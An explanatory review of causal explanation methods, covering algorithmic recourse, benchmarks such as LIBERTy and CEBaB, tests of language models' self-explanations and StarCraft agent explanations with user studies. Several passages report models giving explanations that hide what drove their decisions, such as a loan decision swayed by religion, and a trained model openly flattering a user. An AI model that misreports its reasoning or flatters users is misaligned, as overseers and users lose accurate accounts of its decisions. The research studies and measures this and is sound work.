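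Acting on a proxy has the same problem. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of an insurer whose model associates minivans with low risk because defensive drivers tend to own them. Buying a minivan lowers a driver's predicted risk without making them drive more defensively.

König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action that makes the real outcome favourable with a probability of at least γ. Only actions on causes of the outcome can qualify. If the model's predicted probabilities are still right on average after the action, this also limits how often it can reject people who follow the advice. Accepted people have predicted probabilities of at most 1 and rejected people have at most the threshold t, so for the average to equal γ, the acceptance rate must be at least

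(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 95% and a threshold of 50%, at least 90% of these people will be accepted.

In one simulation, experience and education made programmers more skilled, and a model predicted their skill partly from their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub. Smallest-change advice and causal advice aimed at acceptance both recommended only improving the profile. The model then accepted everyone, but almost nobody became more skilled. The new method recommended a degree or more experience, after which 93% to 98% were skilled, and the model accepted about as many. At the strictest setting, the researchers' formula rated its advice as taking about 100 times as much effort as the causal advice aimed at acceptance. The ratio depends on the formula treating additions to a GitHub profile as almost effortless, but real improvement will often take more effort.

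An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier advice. König and colleagues reply that a lender who promises to accept everyone who follows it is committing to wrong decisions, and that without such a promise the applicant's effort may be wasted when the model changes. They trained other models on the same data and concluded that these were unlikely to accept people who had followed the easier advice. But in their programmer simulation, the other models accepted 66% to 86% of these people. In their Covid screening simulation, they accepted 91% to 100%, compared with 61% to 95% of people who had followed the improvement-focused advice. The easier advice is more likely to fail if the model is retrained on people who have already followed it.

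### When the lender retrains the model

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when many people act on the same advice. If job applicants use software to inflate their GitHub activity, that activity stops predicting skill. An employer who retrains the model will then reject people who followed the advice. A master's degree should keep more of its predictive value, because studying for it improves people's skills.

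They prove that, if there are no hidden confounders and the retrained model is optimal, retraining cannot invalidate advice that meets two conditions. First, the advice must not involve changing an effect of the outcome. Second, neither the decision nor the choice of advice may depend on such effects. The second condition is hard to meet because effects are often good predictors.

König and colleagues show with an example that advice to act on a cause can fail when the model uses an effect. Half of the applicants have a degree, and each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and the others if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are. An employer who requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified will accept all graduates, 55% of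 whom are qualified, and reject inactive applicants without a degree.

If the rejected applicants now get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. The employer cannot distinguish these new graduates from other graduates. If the new graduates make up a fifth of the data used for retraining, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43%, and the new model rejects every graduate, including those the old model accepted.

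An individual calculation would have shown the 18% chance, so a method requiring at least a 50% chance of improvement would not have recommended a degree. The average effect on similar people would not have shown the problem, because 55% of all people would be qualified if they had a degree.

In experiments with simulated data and a causal model fitted to college admissions records, advice aimed at acceptance often failed after the model was retrained. In the admissions case, its acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%, while the rate for advice aimed at improvement held steady in every setting. However, the researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the advice aimed at acceptance always targeted effects. The drop would probably be smaller where gaming the model is hard.

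*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* accounts for the retraining and gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently find a nearly optimal solution that remains stable after people respond to the advice. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* points out that the threshold for a limited good may move when many people improve. If a lender has only a fixed amount to lend, an applicant can therefore become more likely to repay and still not get the loan.

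## The effect of a concept in a text on a language model's answer

A loan form has separate fields for salary and savings, so changing one and rerunning the lender's model is easy. Many decisions depend instead on free text, such as a CV or a patient's description of symptoms. A language model receives this text as a sequence of words, but people want to know how its answer depends on concepts such as gender or experience, which a text can express in many ways.

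Single words are poor units for explaining how a concept affects a model's answer. Suppose a nurse called James mentions in an interview that he is male. Deleting the word "male" may leave the model's answer unchanged, even if the answer depends on his gender, because the name still reveals it. Measuring the effect of gender requires changing everything in the text that expresses it. A word's effect also depends on the words around it. For example, "rude" lowers a restaurant's rating in "the waiter was rude" but not in "the waiter was never rude".

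### Defining the effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined such an effect for images. They treat a concept, such as the presence of a car, as a cause of the image, and the image as a cause of the classifier's output. The causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

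This is an average causal effect in which the intervention is on the scene, and the pixels change as a result.

Comparing a network's outputs on images with and without a concept can give a very different answer from measuring the concept's causal effect. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network's average output therefore differed greatly between red and green images. But when they changed only the colour of each bar, the outputs stayed the same, so colour had no causal effect. TCAV, a method that finds a concept's direction among a network's internal values, still gave colour the highest possible score.

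Recolouring a bar is simple, but nobody can retake a street photo as it would have looked without cars, so Goyal and colleagues used a second network to generate altered versions of realistic images. They warn that this network can bring back the original problem, for instance by adding cars when it is meant to add only bicycles. Their equations also assume that one concept can change without affecting the others. In later work on text, changing one concept can also change the concepts that depend on it.

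### Restaurant reviews edited by people

The first large test of this kind for text used human editors. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. The resulting collection had 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. It gets two if the lobster is terrible and five if the waiter is friendly.

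These pairs can be used to check explanations. A method meant to measure the effect of food quality should predict how much a model's output changes between the original review and the edited one. Abraham and colleagues compared several well-known methods with a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review as its prediction. Most of the methods did no better than the baseline.

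The edited reviews only approximate what the same diner would have written after a different meal. An editor who changes a review to say the food was terrible may leave the praise for the decor intact, whereas a diner who disliked the food might have been harsher about everything.

### LIBERTy's invented worlds

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by designing the process that produces the texts. It defines a structural causal model for each of three tasks, and GPT-4o turns the values of each model's variables into text.

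| Task | Text | What the explained model predicts | Basis for the causal graph | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | A study of nurses in Minnesota | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Published links between diseases and symptoms | 932 |
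| CV screening | A personal statement | Weak, qualified or outstanding applicant | US labour statistics and criticism of screening software | 998 |

One of the nurse equations assigns a department:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + background term, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3.

Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race is a code from 0 to 3. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). James is male and African American, so his gender is 1 and his race code is 0. If his background term is 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which puts him in psychiatry. If he had been a woman, the sum would have been 1.2, which would have put him in intensive care.

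Another equation determines violence from a score that includes 0.5 × (gender + department). Changing James's gender therefore lowers the score by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the change of department, and the total effect includes both.

Each text also has two other background factors, a template (such as a particular order of interview questions) and a persona (such as a few facts about the nurse's life). To make a counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues keep the template, the persona and all the background terms, change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, but the first step is trivial because they recorded the background factors when they made the original text. They also turned off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words, since otherwise the two texts could differ for unrecorded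 reasons.

They used the pairs to test explanations of five models. Three were small models trained on these tasks (DeBERTa, T5 and a version of Qwen-2.5), and the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, answered without such training. The eight explanation methods work in four ways:

- One has a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text to change the concept, and runs the explained model on the result.
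- Five use matching, which finds the three most similar existing texts that have the desired value of the concept. They differ in how they measure similarity.
- One erases the concept from the explained model's internal values.
- One computes Shapley values for concepts, and can only rank concepts over a whole dataset.

### Two ways to score an explanation

The first score, error distance, compares the estimated effect of a change with the effect measured on the counterfactual pair. Each effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each possible answer. The score, which is zero for a perfect estimate, averages three distances between the lists: how far apart they are overall, how much they differ in size, and how much in direction.

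The second, order-faithfulness, measures whether the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two different changes to the same text for each possible answer. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Here is an invented example.

| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of changing gender | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Measured effect of changing age | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
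| Estimated effect of changing gender | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Estimated effect of changing age | +0.02 | −0.07 | +0.05 |

For gender, the error distance is about 0.17. The estimate has nearly the right direction but is much too small. The order is right for "no violence", where gender has the lower value, and for "physical", where it has the higher value, but wrong for "verbal", so order-faithfulness is 2/3. This score is useful for methods that rank concepts without estimating the size of their effects.

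### Matching beats editing

These are the averages over the three tasks and five models.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a fine-tuned model's representations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence representations | 0.49 | 0.65 |
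| Matching on an untuned model's representations | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method trains a DeBERTa model to predict the outcome and treats texts as similar if this model represents them similarly. Its lead is largest when the model it explains is also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same outcome, where its error is 0.16. For GPT-4o its error is 0.48, a little below the 0.52 and 0.53 of the next two methods.

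Generated counterfactuals had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two datasets were made. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by making small edits to short reviews. Language models are good at such edits, so CEBaB partly rewarded imitation of human editors. In LIBERTy, the correct counterfactual follows from the equations, so knowledge of real hospitals isn't enough for Gemini to predict that James would work in intensive care if he were female.

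That is probably only part of the reason. Two of the matching methods look for texts in which the other concepts stay the same, so they also ignore the change of department, yet they still did better than Gemini. In a comparison of four prompts on CVs, the prompt to keep all other concepts fixed also scored slightly better (0.54 and 0.58) than the one that let dependent concepts change (0.57 and 0.54). Toker and colleagues nevertheless call the the second prompt the best and used it in the main experiments. Wording may also matter, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so greetings and phrases change along with the concept and can affect a model's output too. GPT-4o also wrote the matched texts, whereas Gemini's edits keep most of the original wording.

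Editing a text is still a useful test. If a model's output changes when someone edits only the gender in an interview, the edit caused the change. This is a direct effect, whereas LIBERTy measures the total effect. Similarly, the marginal and causal rules for Shapley values give different credits for the same prediction.

### Synthetic texts, chosen graphs and old models

As Toker and colleagues point out, LIBERTy's causal graphs don't have to be true, because it tests explanations of the models, not the world. But the total effect of gender depends on which other concepts change with it, so a different graph could lead to a different ranking of the methods. Some of the equations are also quite artificial. The equation for departments treats race as a number, so the step from African American to Hispanic has the same effect as the step from White to Asian.

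Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and rated them as fluent and coherent. They gave the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both. They could find 94% of the concept values in the texts but only 85% in the personal statements, so some of the effects measured in those statements may come from changes that readers could not see. Real people's personal statements would probably express gender or education less regularly than GPT-4o's do.

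All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. This matters most for the finding that GPT-4o responds little to race, gender and age, which Toker and colleagues attribute to training against bias. GPT-4o also responded less than the specially trained models to symptoms such as general weakness, where bias is not an issue. In the nurse interviews, it responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models did.

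In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used LIBERTy's disease texts to study three newer models. They tried to discover, rather than assume, a graph that describes how a model gets from the text through concepts to a diagnosis. The model proposes the concepts, marks which diseases each one supports, and writes altered texts to fill gaps in the data. A causal discovery algorithm then draws the graph. There is no true graph to compare it with, so the researchers tested whether the graph was stable and whether the supposed causes of a concept predicted that concept well. The graph also depends on the model correctly reporting how it reads each concept.

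### Testing the reasons that models give

People usually get an explanation from a language model by asking for one or by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. These self-explanations often sound convincing. To test them causally, researchers change something in the input and check whether the stated reasons fit the change in the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by comparing each concept's causal effect on the answer with the probability that the model's explanation cites that concept as an influence. In a faithful explanation, the concepts with large effects are the ones the model cites.

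Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on models' decisions that the models do not mention. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, a language model then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the concept and one without. The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They flagged a concept if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

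Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, which it described as too serious a problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In hiring, the flagged effects were between about 3 and 5 percentage points. Several models favoured women or applicants with names that suggest they are Black, and one favoured applicants with better Spanish.

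These effects are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of them include zero. They are averages, so they do not prove that religion determined the outcome of any particular application. A borderline decision can also change because of the wording of the added sentence.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead how much self-explanations help someone predict a model's other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. To avoid unrealistic changes, they took both cases in a pair from existing datasets and allowed them to differ in at most two features. Five other models saw the first case and the answer, and predicted the answer to the second case with and without the explanation. The measure of success is

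(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

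Explanations might help only because any sensible argument for an answer makes related answers easier to guess. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, while those from other models removed 31.7%. A model's own explanations therefore seem to convey some information about it that an outsider lacks, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on that information.

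*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human readers, although how much they help depends on how researchers construct the changed questions.

Another approach is to have the model generate the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then ran them on the edited text. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers first asked for the key evidence behind the original answer, the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important. But these edits changed the answer less often, so an explanation that looks better to a human reader can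 be less faithful.

### Replacing the reasoning itself

A chain of thought can mention the right factors without influencing the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests for this by planting a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and code. An output counts as faithful if the reasoning and answer agree both with and without the planted argument, and if the argument changes the model's later reasoning or its answer. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the model gave a different answer from the one its reasoning supported, without explaining why.

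Under this definition, a model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful because the argument did not change its answer, although most people would consider that good reasoning. This may partly explain why failures were most common in mathematics and code, where errors are easier to detect.

### What a changed answer can establish

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. For example, asking for an explanation can change a language model's answer. Removing a comma can also change it, but no reader would want an explanation that lists commas. This objection is a good one against tests that insert or delete arbitrary words, but weaker against tests that change an applicant's religion or compare two realistic patients.

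Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. If GPT-5.2 reliably swerves when the men and women swap places, it cannot be following a rule of avoiding active measures. Some failures come from randomness, because no one can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness caused less than half of the remaining errors for the two models they checked.

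If a model passes, its explanation fits the changes the researchers tried, but it might not fit others. Even an explanation that predicts all of the model's answers may not describe the steps that produced them, and finding those steps takes experiments on the model's internal values. The models in these tests had no obvious reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

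### Training models to give the reasons that matter

The same tests can be used to train a model. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. They run the model with and without the cue, and reward its reasoning if a second model can use it to predict the answer the first model gives without the cue. When the second model predicts wrongly, the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence and is trained on the new version.

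In one question, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the user added that it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed and did not mention the user's opinion. After training, it first argued that her behaviour was wrong, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The training rewards this admission but does not stop the model from flattering the user.

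On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that a monitor could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Other tests showed much less benefit. When the questions were changed in more varied ways, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

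Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning an inserted word or user opinion if, and only if, it changed the answer. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy. Training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a type of question not used in training. But training on inserted words mostly did not teach models to mention the user's opinion, or vice versa.

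They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but still left the influential words out of their explanations. A model can therefore have information about what influences it without using it to explain itself.

A model's explanations can be made to match its behaviour by changing either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They first trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. For coins left out of this second stage, the match between stated and actual bias (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. They then had a model write rules about which requests it would refuse. Training the rules to fit its behaviour raised another model's success at predicting refusals from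 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the rules cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. Changing the behaviour may be more useful to a developer who wants a safer model, but it does not explain decisions the model made before that training.

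## Explaining a StarCraft II agent, and whether people understand it better

A program that plays a strategy game often chooses an action for a result several steps later. It may build barracks so that it can train soldiers and then attack with them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built a system that explains such actions by following their effects through a causal graph of the game. They then tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the program would do next.

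The program is a reinforcement learning agent, so it learns by trial and error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes how such an agent acts, observes the new state of its environment, and receives a reward, a number that the task's designer sets according to how desirable the result is. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes its total reward. The StarCraft agent is also model-free, meaning that it is not given a model of how its actions change the game and does not explicitly learn one. Explaining its actions by their effects therefore requires a separate causal model.

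### Following the chain to the reward

In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. The agent played a simplified version with four actions: building a supply depot (which allows a larger army), building barracks, training marines and attacking. Nine variables, including the numbers of depots, barracks and army units, describe the state of the game.

An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines, so the equation for that effect applies only to that action. Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand. Their software then estimated the equations from the agent's play during training, updating only the equations for the action taken at each step.

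To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the system starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward:

supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed.

A long chain could overwhelm people, so the system leaves out the middle and keeps the immediate effect and the last steps before the reward.

Suppose the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and it builds another depot. To answer "Why not build barracks?", the system compares the causal chains for the two actions. The barracks chain runs from barracks to army units to destroyed units and buildings, where the depot chain also ends. The system also finds a state in which barracks would have been the better choice, which has three depots. It removes what this state and the actual one have in common, leaving the contrast between one depot and three. The answer people see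 is roughly that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This answer omits the figure of three depots, probably the most useful result of the comparison. A player who knew it could predict when the agent would turn to barracks. (The formal definition of the comparison would not produce this figure. It simulates the effects of building barracks, which would leave the number of depots at one.)

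### Why an action is good and why the agent chose it

The equations describe what actions do in the game, not how the agent chooses them. If an agent chose its actions at random, the same graph would still explain each new depot as a step towards destroying the enemy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the method, acknowledges that such explanations show why an action is worth taking, but not why the agent took it.

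A hand-drawn graph can also omit the real reason for an agent's behaviour. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. A designer who did not foresee this would not draw an arrow from ejecting dust to the reward, so the system could not explain the behaviour.

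Madumal and colleagues checked whether their equations matched what agents do. At each step, they compared every variable's current value with the value its equation predicted, and guessed that the agent would take the action with the largest gap. They tested this in StarCraft and five standard environments, with three ways of fitting the equations. The follow-up replaced the equations with a small decision tree that imitates the agent's choices.

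| Environment | Number of actions | Actions predicted by the best equations | Actions predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 86% | 97% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 3 | 70% | 89% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74% | 82% |
| Moon landing | 4 | 72% | 73% |
| Two-legged walking | 4 | 57% | 68% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 95% | 97% |

The equations did worst on walking, which involves continuous movements that the method does not handle well. They did best on StarCraft, the game used in the study with people. The tree was more accurate than the equations on every task, as expected of a model trained to copy the agent. The follow-up still uses the causal graph, but mainly to remove variables from the tree that have no causal connection with the action. Even a model that copied the agent's choices perfectly could reach them by different steps, as the rival explanations of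 the XOR network did.

### The study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people equally among four groups. One group saw causal explanations, and another saw a more detailed version with extra actions in the graph. A third saw statements of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable", and the last saw no explanations. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing and could ask why it had or had not taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move.

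People who saw the causal explanations predicted 68% of the moves correctly, compared with 63% for the detailed version, 56% for the simple statements and 53% for no explanation. On the researchers' scale, which gave two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", the causal group scored 10.9 out of 16 and the group without explanations 8.5. The difference of 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3) amounts to about one more correct prediction in eight. The causal group's lead of about 2 points over the simple-statement group was also significant. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition, so more causal information did not help.

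On five-point scales, people rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the simple statements for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, by 0.7 to 1 point. Compared with no explanation, the causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. People in the causal group predicted better than these two groups, but did not report significantly better understanding than either.

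Trust did not improve significantly on any of the four measures, which were how predictable, reliable and safe the agent seemed and how much confidence people had in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If it was not, a good explanation should not have raised trust in it.

The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the causal chain was responsible for them. "This action is likely to increase that variable" is also a causal claim, but it omits the rest of the chain and the agent's goal. Knowing the goal might have been enough to produce the same results.

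### Actions that make other actions possible

The follow-up began with 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour written by 30 people. The most common themes were current actions and features of the game, followed by what the agent would do later. People often described what psychologists call an opportunity chain, in which one event enables another, which causes a third. For example, rain followed by frost enables a slip on the ice, which causes an injury.

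A "distal" explanation adds the later action that the current one enables. For example, a user might ask why the agent trains marines instead of building barracks. The original system's explanation is that training marines will give the agent more units, with the goal of destroying the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the army is below its best size of 18 and that training marines will enable an attack. A neural network trained on past games predicts the later action.

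Ninety people each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario. Even there, a test that compared people's total scores rather than their individual answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but did better than causal ones only in the building task, where people also rated distal explanations much higher.

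In that task, participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. Explanations that name upcoming actions give people practice at almost exactly this, so the causal chain may account for little of the large gain. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that a test of whether people can predict the next action cannot allow explanations that reveal it, even though some useful explanations would.

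### "Because" and "if"

Other experiments use much simpler explanations of a single decision. Psychologists often call a sentence with "because" causal and one with "if" counterfactual, although both make causal claims. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared the two using an imaginary app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. One group read explanations like "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". Another read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A third group saw only the decision. Each of the 127 participants judged 40 cases with feedback and 40 more without it.

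| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (sum of ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (sum of ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Only the counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations, and the difference was under five percentage points. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group. But people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the gap in trust was slightly larger.

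The counterfactual sentences also contained more information. As Warren and colleagues point out, "3 units instead of 4" shows where the limit is for someone like John, whereas "because he drank 4 units" only identifies the feature that mattered. The experiment therefore does not show that "if" conveys the same facts better than "because".

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the content of the two kinds of explanation more equal by replacing numbers with phrases such as "more units" or "few units". They also made an unfamiliar version of the task by renaming the features. Units of alcohol became the pH of a chemical, and the app judged whether the chemical was safe to handle. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted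 the app's decisions equally well with either kind. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so these figures do not show whether either kind helped.

In the second experiment, people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations, but this advantage came from the safe cases. In the unsafe cases, their decisions matched more often after causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help when they explicitly mention the bad outcome. Causal explanations mention it in unsafe cases ("He was over the limit because…"), while counterfactual explanations mention it in safe cases ("he would have been over the limit if…"). Unsafe cases matter more for an app meant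 to prevent drunk driving, so the better average for counterfactuals is a poor reason to choose them.

In two further experiments, the app was always wrong. People agreed with it 42% to 43% of the time about alcohol and 52% to 53% of the time about chemicals, and the wording made no difference. They apparently relied on what they already knew about drinking, which made them worse at predicting a faulty app's output but less likely to accept its wrong advice.

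### When people already know the subject

Prior knowledge can also interfere with correct causal information. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, seeing less of her friends and watching less television. Among people given no further information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The share was 82.7% among those who saw a short text about what affects weight and 80.1% among those who saw a causal diagram.

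A question about managing type 2 diabetes had the opposite result among people without the disease. A diagram raised their share of correct answers from 70% to 87%. Among people with the disease, the share fell from 62% to 50%, but there were only 23 of them and the drop was not significant. In a third experiment, the diagrams made people less confident about weight and those without diabetes more confident about diabetes.

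In the last experiment, people could read the diagrams well enough to answer about 80% of questions about invented machines, robots and aliens correctly. But causal information lowered the share of people who correctly answered a question about retirement savings from 70% to 58%, whether or not they had experience with retirement plans. It made no significant difference to a new question about diabetes, so its benefit to beginners is less certain than the harm it does in familiar subjects.

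*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier study, found the same harm among 337 people. They chose the correct answer 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. Their written reasons mixed the information with their own experience and preferences. For example, one person thought a healthy diet was the hardest change to make, while another thought it was one of the easiest. Among people shown diagrams, those who said they had relied only on the information provided tended to do better, and among people given texts, those whose beliefs partly matched the information tended to do worse.

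Some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect different priorities rather than confusion. The correct answer to one question was to take blood pressure medication, but one participant preferred exercise because "we're overmedicating people". Such differences can't explain why people did worse when given more information, but they make the scores a rough measure of understanding. The experiments also concern advice about the world, not explanations of a program's decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a more practical finding, that people decide better when they see only the part of a causal model that bears on their decision.

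### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than testing their understanding, and many developers do neither. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. More recent work still often measures which explanations people like. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for example, participants ranked causal explanations, counterfactual explanations and no explanation for the behaviour of smart homes and offices, and rated how clear and useful the explanations were.

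Such ratings are a poor guide to what people have learned. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to work out which goal an agent was pursuing in Pac-Man. Their confidence and their sense of having understood the explanations had little to do with whether they were right. Warren and colleagues describe a more worrying case, a simulated app for diabetics. People who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative felt they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than people who saw none. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

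*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites studies in which counterfactuals improved comprehension without raising satisfaction, and others in which they raised satisfaction and trust without improving prediction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used a loan task, in which people given counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than people given explanations based on the applicant's features. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of explanations vary in size and direction with the task, the type of explanation and the study design.

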